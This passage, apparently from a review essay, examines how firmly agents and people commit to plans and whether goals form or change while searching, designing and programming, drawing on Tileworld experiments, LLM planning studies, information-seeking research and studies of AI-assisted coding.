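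In another set of problems, the painter had several brushes but could use each only once. Early commitment was faster here, because the delaying planner kept assigning the same brush to different jobs. A third problem involved five walls, two colours and two rollers. Neither strategy solved it within 500 seconds, but a mixture of the two took 4 seconds. Veloso and Stone switched between the strategies by hand, so this doesn't show that a program could find a good mixture.

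All of these planners start with a complete list of goals. When a least-commitment planner finishes, any choices it has left open, such as when to call the florist, don't affect whether the plan meets those goals.

### Tileworld

These planners also assume that nothing changes while they plan. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an agent for a changing world but left open how readily it should override its existing plans. To study such questions, Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated robot and world with adjustable settings, which they described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990).

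Tileworld is a grid containing an agent, tiles, obstacles and holes. The agent earns points by filling holes with tiles, while new holes appear and old ones vanish. Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how one version of the agent chooses its target. It divides a hole's points by a rough measure of the work involved:

value of a hole = points / (distance from agent to hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed)

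For example, a hole worth 12 points might be 4 squares from the agent and need one tile, which is 1 square from the hole. Its value is 12 / (4 + 2) = 2. A hole worth 20 points that is 10 squares from the agent and needs one tile 5 squares from the hole has a value of 20 / (10 + 10) = 1, so the agent chooses the 12-point hole.

Once it has a target, the agent ignores a new hole unless it is worth more than the target by some fixed number of points. If that number is 5, a new hole worth 4 points more than the target doesn't interrupt the agent, but one worth 6 points more makes it reconsider. Raising the number makes the agent more committed to its target.

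Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the world and replaced this rule with a timer. Their "cautious" agents reconsidered at every tick, while their "bold" agents reconsidered only after filling the hole they were heading for. According to Cariani, the bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

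In a later and larger experiment, commitment did not become a handicap even when the world changed quickly. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack gave her agents more to think about by making them refuel, build stockpiles and look for tiles whose shape matched the hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. The gap widened and then narrowed as the rate of change increased, and it was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates.

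Pollack explains the peak by two effects that both grow as the world speeds up. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them. In a faster world, more options appear and the agent has less time for each, so ignoring most of them helps more. But the agent also finishes only a few of its tasks in a fast world, which makes a missed opportunity more serious. Her committed agents could still respond to an exceptional option, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents could not, which may be why the two experiments differ at high speeds.

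### When to reopen a settled intention

An agent that commits to its plans still needs a check on new options that takes much less effort than deliberation but is a reasonable guide to what deliberation would conclude. Cariani argues that earlier proposals either take too much effort or are poor guides.

Comparing points takes little computation, but it works only when points are what matters. Suppose a Tileworld agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible, has 95, and is on its way to a distant hole worth 10. If a hole worth 5 opens beside it, the agent should take it, but a rule that compares points will ignore it. A timer takes no account of what has changed. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would work for any task, but deliberation already does that, so the check would save almost no computation.

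Cariani's solution is to look at the separate factors that make an option desirable, which he calls its determinants, and to use only those that the agent knows at little or no cost. The agent reopens an intention if, for at least one such determinant *dᵢ*,

*dᵢ*(new option) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > *τᵢ*

where *τᵢ* is a threshold for that determinant. In Tileworld, points and distance can each have their own threshold.

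The user already knows how much the sister likes her favourite restaurant. If she likes it sufficiently more than Saturday's restaurant, a Friday cancellation at the favourite should be enough to make the user reconsider the date. A newly opened restaurant that might be quieter wouldn't prompt the user to reconsider, because the user would have to visit it to find out.

Cariani's rule compares a new option only with an existing answer to the same question. If the user hasn't chosen a cake, hearing about another bakery doesn't override anything, because the cake will come up in the ordinary course of planning. The rule therefore covers details that are already settled and gives no guidance on when to settle the open ones.

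The rule will make some mistakes. An agent following it never considers a restaurant that is slightly better in six ways, but does consider one that is far cheaper and worse in every other way. How often this matters depends on the thresholds, and Cariani gives no method for setting them. He also reports no simulations, though he thinks it is urgent to compare the rule with its rivals in Tileworld and elsewhere.

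### Committing to a plan without seeing everything

A language model planning a task often can't observe the whole situation. It can plan as far as its observations allow, then observe again and continue, or it can guess the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, call the first strategy conservative and the second aggressive.

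In their first task, Coin Collector, the agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. Some aggressive agents also received statistical hints, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86% of the time. The researchers ran 100 such problems with three language models. When the models wrote their own plans, the agent reached the coin in nearly every run, but the resources used differed. The table gives averages per problem across the three models.

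| Strategy | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative, no hints | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no hints | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with hints | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive until it has failed a set number of times, then conservative, with hints | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Without hints, guessing saved about half a call per problem and caused nearly three failures. With hints, it saved more than 40% of the calls but still failed much more often than the conservative strategy. The conservative agents never received the hints, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of having the hints from the value of committing to them. A conservative agent could have used the hints only to choose which door to try first.

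The second task, ALFWorld, is closer to ordinary life. The agent has to move an object from one room of a house to another without knowing how the rooms connect or where the objects are, but it can use common sense about where things are usually kept. Agents that wrote their own plans showed the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues also tested agents that wrote a formal description of the problem and passed it to a conventional planning program. In ALFWorld, these agents often failed to finish the task, and the conservative ones had more failed attempts than the aggressive ones.

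The aggressive agents that wrote formal descriptions also treated the more likely hints almost as facts. One model sometimes reasserted a probable connection after observing that it wasn't there. The researchers calculated the hints from the test problems themselves, so the hints were accurate and the study didn't measure the harm from bad ones, though that harm is a reasonable worry.

Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning when an agent has no reliable background knowledge, or when a failure would be damaging or irreversible, as in automating a laboratory procedure. They recommend aggressive planning when background knowledge is reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, such as a wrong click on a familiar website. When both sets of considerations apply, they suggest mixing the two approaches. The advice is sensible, but they haven't tested it in such settings. They measure safety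 by the number of failed attempts, and a rejected action changes nothing in their simulator.

Parts of the same job can call for different strategies. An assistant arranging the dinner could safely guess at the wording of a draft invitation, but it should be slower to assume that the restaurant allows outside cakes before paying a nonrefundable deposit.

### People who have not settled the goal

In all these experiments, the agent started with a fixed goal. The walls needed certain colours, each hole had a set score, and the coin was in a named room. The agents left open the order of their steps, their next target or their route. The results are good evidence that no single degree of commitment suits every artificial agent, and that the best degree depends on the structure of the task, how fast things change and how serious a mistake would be. They don't measure how much delay helps someone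 who is still working out what they want.

An agent in Coin Collector can find a missing connection by walking through a door, but a user who hasn't decided whether the dinner should be a surprise can't find the answer by observation. They might learn something from the sister's husband, but they would still have to decide. An assistant that knew 86% of people enjoy surprise parties could make the same mistake as the aggressive agents by treating that figure as if it settled the matter for this user.

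Cariani leaves open whether his argument applies to people. He suggests that an agent might keep a rough model of its own preferences for quick checks, and that if this proves to be the best design for machines, theories of human planning should probably include it too. Such a model would help the user compare restaurants, but it wouldn't help them decide on the surprise while they have no preference about it.

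Unlike these agents, people also give up plans without reconsidering them. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, points out that this happens often, especially when people's surroundings are unstable. He proposes that plans should have "plasticity", meaning that they should adapt to the demands of the planner's environment. A user who was half planning a surprise may stop thinking about it during a busy week. If the user hasn't mentioned it since Monday, an assistant can't tell whether they dropped the idea, settled it or are still deciding.

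Acting early can also change what it makes sense to want. Makowski lists a snowball effect among Bratman's reasons for keeping to a plan, in which acting on an intention changes the world in ways that can make it more sensible to continue. Once the user has paid a deposit and eleven people have arranged babysitters, a Saturday dinner makes more sense than it did on Wednesday. That helps a user who had already decided on a dinner. But if the user was still wondering whether the sister would prefer a quiet weekend by the sea, an assistant that books quickly may make that choice for them.

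## Whether people know what they are looking for before they search

Suchman claims that people often can't say what they want until they come across it. Testing this requires a task in which the goal is open at the start, such as searching for information. People who search a library or the web leave a record of their questions, so researchers can compare the early ones with the later ones.

If the questions change, the person may have started with an undecided need and formed a definite one during the search. Or the need may have been latent, meaning that it stayed the same while the person learned the words for it.

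### Needs that people can't state

Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, distinguishes four levels of information need. Suppose the user has to give a toast at their sister's dinner and feels that the draft lacks something, but can't say what. Taylor calls this a visceral need. It becomes a conscious need when the user has a vague idea that the toast should include something about the family's past. It becomes a formalized need when the user can state a question, such as what their home town was like in the year the sister was born. It becomes a compromised need when the user asks the librarian for "local history, 1980s" because that is how the library arranges its books.

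Taylor took the levels from earlier work on questions. For this paper he recorded interviews with librarians, mostly in specialist libraries, and had about twenty undergraduates write accounts of their searches. The librarians described people who asked for one thing and needed another. A request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Some people eventually admitted, "But this is really what I want to know", which suggests they had known all along. But one librarian described the job as helping the inquirer "decide what it is he wants". Taylor's levels fit both cases. He calls the visceral need the "actual" need, as if it were already complete, but he also writes that it changes as the person learns more.

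*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) gives a reason to expect vague requests. Someone in an "anomalous state of knowledge" (ASK) notices that what they know is inadequate for solving a problem, but they generally can't specify what would help because that is what they don't know. The paper criticises "best-match" systems, which return the document that most resembles the request. A request comes from what the user doesn't know, so there is little reason to expect it to resemble a document, which sets out what its author knows.

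To see whether they could build a different kind of system, Belkin and colleagues interviewed 27 people, most of whom were about to have a literature search done at the University of London. The interviews covered each person's research, the problem behind the search and the information wanted. A program then drew a map of the problem by linking words that occurred close together. A link gained 50 points each time its two words were adjacent, 33 if they were elsewhere in the same sentence and 25 if they were in neighbouring sentences. Seventeen people returned questionnaires, and they generally found their maps adequate.

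After adding eight written requests, the researchers judged that best-match searching would suit only two of the 35 people, but this figure depends on their own reading of the maps. They also recorded each person only once, before the search, so the study is evidence that needs start out vague, but not that they change.

### Kuhlthau's stages

Kuhlthau (1991), in *Inside the Search Process*, followed people through whole searches and divided the process into six stages.

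| Stage | Task | Common feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Recognise a need for information | Uncertainty |
| Selection | Choose a general topic | Optimism |
| Exploration | Read about the topic | Confusion, frustration, doubt |
| Formulation | Form a focus, or personal view of the topic | Clarity |
| Collection | Gather information on the focus | Confidence |
| Presentation | Finish and use the results | Relief, and satisfaction or disappointment |

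She developed the stages by studying 26 able high school seniors, who wrote two research papers in a year and had a good deal of freedom to choose their topics. They kept journals during the first paper and logs of their sources during the second, and she interviewed six of them six times. Four years later, 20 of the 26 answered the same questionnaire again, and in a third study she reinterviewed four of the six. The fourth study surveyed 147 seniors at six schools, and the fifth surveyed 385 users of academic, public and school libraries. Both surveys covered people's thoughts and feelings at the beginning, middle and end of a search.

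In the largest study, people's descriptions of their topics became narrower and clearer as they went on, and their confidence rose. But even at the end, only half made a focused statement about their topic. Kuhlthau, Heinström and Todd (2008) later interviewed 574 school students at three points and confirmed the model, though they also found individual patterns.

These studies are good evidence that people can start a search before they know what they want from it. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because most participants had a term paper to write, and a student who has just been told to pick a topic doesn't have one yet. About 50 people in the largest study were public library users with problems from their own lives or jobs. Kuhlthau found similar stages among them, but they were more confident at the start than the students were.

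### Berrypicking

In the classical model of information retrieval, a person expresses a need as one query. The system compares the query with short representations of documents, such as index terms, and returns one set of results. In the 1960s, Gerard Salton improved on this by having users say which of the first results they liked and adjusting the query to match. Bates (1989), in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, points out that Salton still assumed the need stayed the same, so a user who decided to look for something else after reading some of the results would have spoiled Salton's experiment.

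Bates argues that in real searches, each new piece of information can give people a new idea of what to look for. She calls this an evolving search. People also collect what they need a little at a time, at every stage, instead of getting it all from one final set of results. She calls this berrypicking, because huckleberries are scattered over the bushes and have to be picked one by one. Someone could berrypick without changing what they were looking for, but Bates concentrates on searches in which people do both.

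She describes six common search techniques, and the search for the toast could involve all of them. The user starts with a *subject search*, looking up the home town in a bibliography, and finds a local history. A footnote leads to a magazine article about the closing of the town's swimming baths (*footnote chasing*). The article mentions a women's swimming club, and the user remembers that their grandmother belonged to it. The user now wants to know about the club and has lost interest in the rest of the town.

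The user looks through several years of the magazine (a *journal run*) and finds a photograph of the grandmother in a bathing cap. The user then finds a recent history of the club through a citation index, which lists later works that refer to a given one (*citation searching*). The history's author has also published interviews with former members (*author searching*), and one of them remembers the grandmother teaching half the street to swim. On the shelf beside the interviews is a book of old school songs (*area scanning*), including one that the sister used to sing. The photograph, the story and the song came from different stages of the search, and a perfect answer to the first query would have contained none of them.

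Bates draws on earlier studies, mostly of academics. She cites a survey in which more than 87% of social scientists said they got references from abstracting journals only occasionally, rarely or never. This supports her point that people search in a variety of ways, but it doesn't show that their needs change as they search, because someone with a fixed need can also follow footnotes.

### A new need or new words

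A critic could say that the user's need never changed. The user wanted a touching family story for the toast all along, and the town and the club were only places to look for one. Bates allows for this reading, since she describes the searcher as moving towards a general goal. Both descriptions could be right, because the user wanted to improve the toast throughout, while the narrower aim changed.

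The two readings differ on what the user would have accepted at the beginning. Suppose the librarian had immediately produced a lively account of the town in the year the sister was born. The need for a family story was probably already there if the user would have turned the account down as not quite what they were after, and probably wasn't if they would have copied it out and gone home happy.

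We can't tell from a change of question alone whether a person wants to know something different. One of Taylor's students wanted to know how a particular Philco amplifier worked in a particular memory unit. The student ran out of material and asked instead how to analyse amplifiers of that general type, but may still have wanted to understand the Philco.

Hider (2004), in *User redefinition of search goals through interaction with an information retrieval system*, found that search results quite often led library catalogue users to revise their goals, and that they sometimes then ran a new search. This is the most direct evidence against the view that a searcher's need is fixed, though it comes from a pilot study.

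In *Search goal redefinition through user‐system interaction* (2007), Hider used logs from FirstSearch, a database search service, and coded the queries in each session by how their concepts were related. A method like this can treat a switch from "car" to "automobile" as new wording and a switch from "car" to "bicycle" as a new goal. A switch from "swimming" to "women's swimming clubs" is harder to classify, because the person may have wanted the clubs from the start. Hider acknowledges in *Constructing an index of search goal redefinition through transaction log analysis* (2007) that logs are a relatively indirect way to study what people are thinking.

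Other researchers followed the same people for longer. In *Ongelman jäsentymisen yhteys tiedonhaun muutoksiin tehtäväprosessin aikana*, Pennanen and Vakkari studied eleven students during a four-month seminar in which each had to write a research proposal. They compared changes in the students' thinking with changes in their search terms and tactics. In *Changes of search terms and tactics while writing a research proposal*, Vakkari, Pennanen and Serola (2003) examined how students' growing understanding of a topic was related to the terms they chose. But a student who understands a topic better will probably choose different terms whether or not the goal has changed, so this comparison can't show by itself which of the two readings is right.

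Changes in what people find relevant would be more informative. According to Kuhlthau, general information stops being relevant once a person has a focus. This could be because the person now wants something else or has already read enough general information. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking people to judge descriptions of the same unread articles early and late in a search, and to explain any change. Kuhlthau named changes in relevance as a subject for further study. Vakkari says in *Information search patterns in complex tasks* that how searching evolves during a task is still not well known.

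### Searching through conversation

Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, analysed users' messages in 8,133 chatbot conversations, 670 from a commercial collection and 7,463 from a public one called PRISM. A program looked for explicit signs of nine kinds of content, such as a budget, a location, a comparison or a correction. In 18% of the commercial conversations and 19% of the PRISM ones, the user's last message introduced a kind that had not come up before. Among conversations with any of this content, 32% of the commercial ones and 25% of the PRISM ones had no single message containing every kind found in that conversation.

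People often spread a request over several messages, but this doesn't mean their needs changed. Someone who asks for a light laptop and later adds "under $900" may have had that limit in mind from the start, or thought of it only after seeing the prices. Tannenbaum accepts that transcripts alone can't distinguish between late disclosure, learning and a real change of preference.

A chatbot also tends to give one composed answer, where a search engine gives a list of pages. *ConSearcher* (2026) argues that users therefore have to work out a vague aim while writing the prompt instead of while browsing. If Bates is right that people revise their needs when they run into unexpected material, a composed answer could cut that revision short. A chatbot might have written the user an excellent paragraph about the home town without showing them the footnote about the baths.

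*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) reports a study in which people were asked to spend eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning. Forty were randomly assigned to ChatGPT and 40 to Google with its AI summaries removed, but only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished. ChatGPT users described starting with a narrow question in 33% of their diary entries and browsing without a specific need in 9%. For Google users, the figures were 4% and 44%. One person asked ChatGPT how much of each macronutrient a balanced meal should have and got a meal plan, then an offer of a grocery list. A Google user with a similar question found a dietitian's explanation of the recommended ranges. The Google group scored slightly higher on a final test, averaging 12.86 against 11.62, but the difference was not statistically significant.

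This is some evidence that chatbots reduce browsing, but it doesn't show that the ChatGPT users worked out what they wanted sooner. Their questions were often narrow because they gave their own height and weight or continued an old conversation. The researchers had also chosen each day's topic. Because so many people dropped out, the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

Outside experiments, people often use other parts of the web before they ask a chatbot. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) tracked the web activity of a panel in the United States and Britain during February 2026. For the average user, other web activity came only before the chatbot in 18% of chatbot sessions and only after it in 10.5%. Some of those who used the web first may have worked out what they needed there and then gone to the chatbot with a definite question.

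Another 34% of chatbot sessions involved no other web activity, compared with 19.5% of the same users' search-engine sessions. In those chatbot sessions, the chatbot may have given the person what they needed, but the person may also have given up or continued in a phone app that the researchers could not observe. People may also take different kinds of questions to chatbots than to search engines. None of these studies surveyed people before, during and after a search about what they wanted, so they can't establish whether a composed answer shortens the process in which a need forms.

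### From searches to other intentions

Most searches serve a wider plan, as the search in the library served the toast. The planning theory can easily explain why the user intended to find something for the toast without having decided what. The view that missing details are hidden preferences can explain it too. On that view, the user always preferred a story about the grandmother to a description of the town, and only learned in the library that such a story existed. To rule this out, researchers would need to find people who knew about both options from the start and still had no preference. This is closer to what researchers look for in experiments on constructed preferences.

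Searchers also can't describe information they lack, as Belkin and colleagues argue, but other planners may not have this difficulty. A user may know perfectly well what the surprise party would involve and still be undecided about it. So vague requests in libraries are not, by themselves, evidence that people's intentions are equally vague elsewhere.

Kuhlthau's unfocused searchers may be more informative about intentions in general. Some may have found a focus later, while writing, as she suggests, and others may not have needed one. An observer who assumed that everyone who completed a search was looking for something definite would have been wrong about some of them.

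## Whether goals change while a design or program is being made

Unlike a searcher, who can't describe information they lack, a designer can have all the relevant facts and still not know what to make. Designers also usually start from a written brief, so researchers can compare what it asked for with what the designer ended up trying to do.

Herbert Simon described design as a search for a solution that meets a known goal. Poon and Maher (1997), in *Coevolution and Emergence in Design*, call it naive to assume that the problem stays the same during the search. In their co-evolution model (*Modeling Design Exploration as Co-Evolution*, Maher and Poon, 1996), the designer searches among possible requirements as well as possible solutions, and discoveries in one search redirect the other.

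*Co-evolution as a computational and cognitive model of design* (Maher and Tang, 2003) describes a computer version of the model. The program starts with a population of candidate designs and a fitness function, which scores each design against the current requirements. It keeps the best designs, recombines and randomly changes them, and scores the results, repeating this until the designs are much alike. It then derives a new fitness function from the designs and uses it to search a population of possible requirements in the same way. The requirements that survive determine how it scores designs in the next round. The program can stop only after a search for designs, because a new set of requirements may not yet have a matching design.

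Maher and Tang looked for the same alternation in a recording of a design student, though they don't think that people design by random mutation. The student had 40 minutes to design an electric kettle that would prevent scalds. In the first six minutes or so, the student listed most of what the kettle needed, including a safe lid, a large handle and stability. Around the 17th minute, while redrawing the lid, the student realised that the kettle needed a logo. Around the 27th, the student noticed that a tall, thin kettle could tip over and decided on a wide base.

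The logo was a new requirement, but the wide base only made the original stability requirement more specific, which fits Henry Richardson's account of how people specify their ends well. The student also checked the original requirements in the brief several times. The general algorithm has no such step, so unless its builder protects some requirements, it could drop one because the surviving designs do badly on it. An assistant that worked this way might stop looking for a nut-free kitchen because the best restaurants didn't have one.

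### Litter on Dutch trains

Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, studied nine industrial designers with between 5 and 20 years of experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train while thinking aloud. An experimenter had information sheets on separate topics, such as a survey of passengers, and handed one over whenever the designer asked about its topic. Five design teachers later scored the results.

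The designers all interpreted the brief differently and kept adjusting it as they worked. The one whose design got the highest overall score noticed in the 20th minute that the brief said "system" and concluded that he also had to get the litter out of the train. He later went back to the existing method of emptying the bins, and gave up an idea for building the bin into a seat because he was short of time.

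Another designer changed the problem more drastically, when a partial solution led him to a problem that nobody had asked him to solve. In the 26th minute, he thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, and asked whether that was outside the assignment. Then he realized that trains already had a way to get rid of waste, the toilets. He asked about them and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the track. He adopted the goal of changing that too, and began to sketch a container that would suck in litter and compress it. He later asked to confer with the railway about his reading of the brief.

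All nine designers also had the idea of collecting newspapers separately. According to the information sheets, newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, passengers left them on luggage racks, cleaners complained about them and the railway was considering recycling. Once the designers connected these facts, they redefined the problem, checked the new version against their earlier ideas and modified their designs. Each thought the idea was original, but 21 students given the same assignment in an earlier study had thought of it too.

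This agreement suggests that a partial solution can change a designer's goal in a predictable way. An assistant that had read the same sheets could probably have guessed that the designers would want to separate the newspapers. How they would do it would have been harder to guess, since some designers added a rack to each bin and others planned for a whole compartment or carriage. The assistant would have been unlikely to guess that one of them would work on the toilets.

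The study tracked the designers' goals but not the railway's. A client who has ordered a litter bin may not want to pay for new toilets, even if the designer's work led naturally to them. The designer who asked to confer with the railway seems to have recognised that he could discover the new goal but needed the client to approve it.

These designers worked alone in a laboratory, but *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that problem and solution also regularly changed together in a real design team. The team leader often started these changes.

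### Seeing what one has drawn

Designers can also discover what they want by looking at their own work. In *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, Schön and Wiggins (1992) discuss an architecture student they call Petra, who was designing a school. She had drawn six classrooms and found them "too small in scale to do much with", so she rearranged them into three L-shapes, intending only to fix the scale. Looking at the new drawing, she saw that each L also put neighbouring grades together and that the three Ls made up a space that was more of a "home base".

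Schön and Wiggins call this pattern "seeing-moving-seeing", and they count an evolving intention among the things that designing produces. They say Petra didn't start with all these aims because she wasn't aware of everything the change would affect, and because nobody can keep so many considerations in mind at once. But she could recognise a good result when she saw it. From then on, she might hesitate to make any change that would spoil the home base.

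Petra's words suggest that she had some of these aims before she made the drawing. She said that grouping the grades was "more what I wanted to do educationally anyway", so she already had that preference and discovered only that the drawing satisfied it. She said nothing similar about the home base. Schön and Wiggins write that the drawing gave her access to parts of her "appreciative system", her capacity to judge what is good in a design. That description is compatible with the view that missing details are hidden preferences. The example is also very short, and Schön and Wiggins warn that so little evidence may mislead them about how Petra's thinking was organised.

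### Requirements that appear during programming

In software, the brief is a specification, which states what a program should do. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gave two reasons why programmers can't finish it before they start building. First, the available technology may force them to change it. For example, if they store a list in a fixed-size block of memory, the specification has to include a maximum length. Second, a choice they make while building may give them an idea for an improvement. A programmer who reuses an existing pattern-matching routine for a text editor's search command may find that it allows more elaborate searches, and add them to the specification.

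Both arguments would apply even to a customer with perfectly definite preferences. The customer might still want a list of unlimited length but accept a limit, or might always have preferred elaborate searches without knowing that they were easy to provide. In either case, only the specification has to change.

In a study published in 1990, Raymonde Guindon observed experienced software designers thinking aloud while they designed a system to control a set of lifts. The designers moved back and forth between levels of detail, rather than completing the requirements and then working steadily down to the details. They noticed missing requirements while working on partial solutions. Any lift passenger might expect some requirements of this sort, so a designer can notice one late without anybody's goal having changed.

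Nuseibeh (2001), in *Weaving together requirements and architecture*, turned such observations into a method. In his Twin Peaks model, developers work on the requirements and the program's overall structure at the same time, adding detail to each in turn. One of his reasons is that requirements often emerge only after users have tried a prototype, a problem the software engineer Barry Boehm called "I'll Know It When I See It". Nuseibeh accepts that the economic arguments for understanding requirements early are compelling, and he wants developers to identify the core ones before they settle the structure. He bases the model on industrial experience, doesn't count how many requirements appear late, and leaves open which kinds of requirement are the most stable.

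### Late decisions or late disclosure

In a 2001 talk, the software researcher Richard Taylor suggested that it may be impossible to write requirements well until the program's structure is in place. He offered this as an alternative to the standard explanations, such as bad engineering, bad discipline and lack of time, for why developers so often write requirements after the fact, if at all. Many requirements engineers would instead blame late changes on poor elicitation, the work of finding out what customers need.

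The standard explanation is certainly right in some cases. Suppose a caterer's website has no way to report allergies because the developer never spoke to the kitchen, and the developer adds a form for this after a complaint. Nobody's goal has changed. In the terms used for the sister's dinner, the allergy form was an unsaid detail.

Berry and Wing (1984) observed that people had produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. They proposed that both methods work because the developers have already thought carefully about the problem once before they make the final version. If so, people can sometimes work out their requirements without seeing a prototype. But those requirements may not have existed beforehand, because writing a specification also involves making decisions.

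The most obvious experiment has the same weakness. Researchers could give some projects a highly skilled interviewer and others an ordinary one, then count the late changes. Fewer changes in the first group would show that good interviews help, but not whether the interviewer uncovered existing preferences or prompted the customer to form them earlier.

A more informative experiment would randomly give people with the same task different prototypes. Before seeing one, each person would read about all the main options and say which they preferred, or that they hadn't decided. After working with their prototype, they would try the others. If people mostly came to want the same things whichever prototype they had started with, and these matched their early answers, the late requirements were probably there from the start. If people who had been undecided kept wanting whatever their first prototype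 had, the prototype probably helped to form the goal. Researchers would also have to ask the reason for each change when it happened, because people may later remember a new wish as an old one.

### Building software by prompting

People who build software by prompting an AI leave a written record of what they ask for and when. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) traces the term "vibe coding" to Andrej Karpathy, who used it in February 2025 for a conversational way of programming in which the developer largely stops inspecting the code. The article describes this as suitable for prototypes and experiments but raises the question of whether it can produce large business systems. It proposes basing development on a specification, which renews the older argument for deciding what to build before building it.

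People mostly don't specify everything first. *Programming by Chat* (2026) examined 11,579 sessions and found that requests to modify or correct code were more common than requests for something new. But people may correct an AI because it misunderstood them or made a mistake, not only because they now want something else. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study based on interviews and online discussions, describes programmers as trying to "communicate and refine" their goals, though communicating a goal is different from refining it.

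For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 AI coding sessions from open-source developers and had a language model assign each one to a type. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps correcting the AI while pursuing a stable goal. "Mind changers", who change the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the AI wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Yet users pushed back against the AI's work in almost half of all turns, so most of this pushback doesn't seem to come from people changing their goals.

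These percentages may understate how often goals change. People can change their minds between sessions, and the developers in the study were early adopters who had agreed to share their work. An overall goal can also stay the same while many details are undecided. Someone who always wanted a website for their sister's party may reject a public guest list when they see it, even if they had no view about guest lists before.

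In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) studied what prompts people's requests during a session. They built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions. A language model divided what each real user wanted into separate outcomes or pieces of information, which the researchers call intents. It also identified any condition that led the user to raise an intent, such as a failed test or something the user learned from the AI. It did the same for conditions that led the user to drop an intent, such as a new fact that made another approach look better.

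A late request may have been planned from the beginning. Some requests depend on an earlier step being complete, as when a developer plans to ask for a test once a feature exists. The researchers also chose only sessions in which the user had objected to something the AI did, so the sample may contain more changes than usual.

Kim and colleagues also gave the full list of intents to a simpler simulated user, which tended to state everything in its first few messages. In 77.5% of its sessions, it asked for something before the real user had. A judge scored its replies at 26 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's, compared with 53 for the simulator that waited for the right conditions. Real users may have held some requests back, but they didn't begin by stating a finished specification. Tests of AI assistants that start from a finished specification therefore leave out much of how people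 work.

Some people do decide what they want before building starts. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with no programming background who wanted an app to manage school trips. She wrote a specification, had the AI build the app, tested it and corrected its bugs. She knew the problem from her own workplace, which probably made it easier to write down what she needed.

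Chakraborty and Steghöfer (*Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, 2026) plan to study how prompts change over time and how this depends on the user. They point out that a prompt often mixes what the person needs with a particular way to provide it. Someone who asks for a public guest list and later asks for private replies may have wanted all along to know who was coming, and changed only the method. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) recommends that assistants detect when a user's goal seems to have shifted and confirm the new one before continuing. This would at least let the user say that only the method has changed.

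### Standards that shift as people judge the results

A person's goal can stay the same while their idea of a good result changes. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues named one form of this "criteria drift". People grading language model outputs needed criteria to grade by, but discovered and revised those criteria as they read. Their tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria based on the user's reactions to outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) extends this approach with Attune, a tool that looks for what items with the same score have in common and what separates them from items with other scores. It turns these patterns into scoring rules, so users don't have to state their rules in advance.

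In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people used a chatbot for two weeks and rated its answers, then rated the answers from 71 conversations again later. Some changed their rating after running the code or cooking the recipe, and others after checking the answer elsewhere. The clearest systematic change was in how much they trusted the answers. A changed rating doesn't necessarily mean a changed goal, since someone who marks down a recipe because the cake collapsed has learned something about the recipe and may have wanted the same cake all along.

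To detect a change in the standard itself, researchers need people to judge something that hasn't changed. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) did this with research ideas generated by AI. The researchers tuned a system to people's ratings from a first round, then collected a second round of ratings that included control ideas. They used the controls to separate any improvement in the system's ideas from a change in the raters' standards.

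*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applied the same principle to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Between 2023 and 2024, people's verdicts on models that had not changed became steadily harsher. The same individuals became stricter over time, so new users don't fully explain the shift. People changed their judgments of whether answers were good enough, but not of which answer was better. If other preferences behave this way, an assistant can rely on an old comparison between two restaurants for longer than on an old remark that one of them was fine.

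## Whether unstated background assumptions are part of an intention

People who reject a result on sight are sometimes applying a standard they already had. A user who objects to a restaurant two hundred miles away would have objected just as firmly before the assistant started looking, despite never having thought about distance. Philosophers and lawyers have discussed several similar cases where it is hard to say whether the speaker intended the condition that the helper broke.

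Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example of an unstated assumption in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order. Surely the speaker need not have, but the complaint still seems fair, and it is about what the speaker meant at the time.

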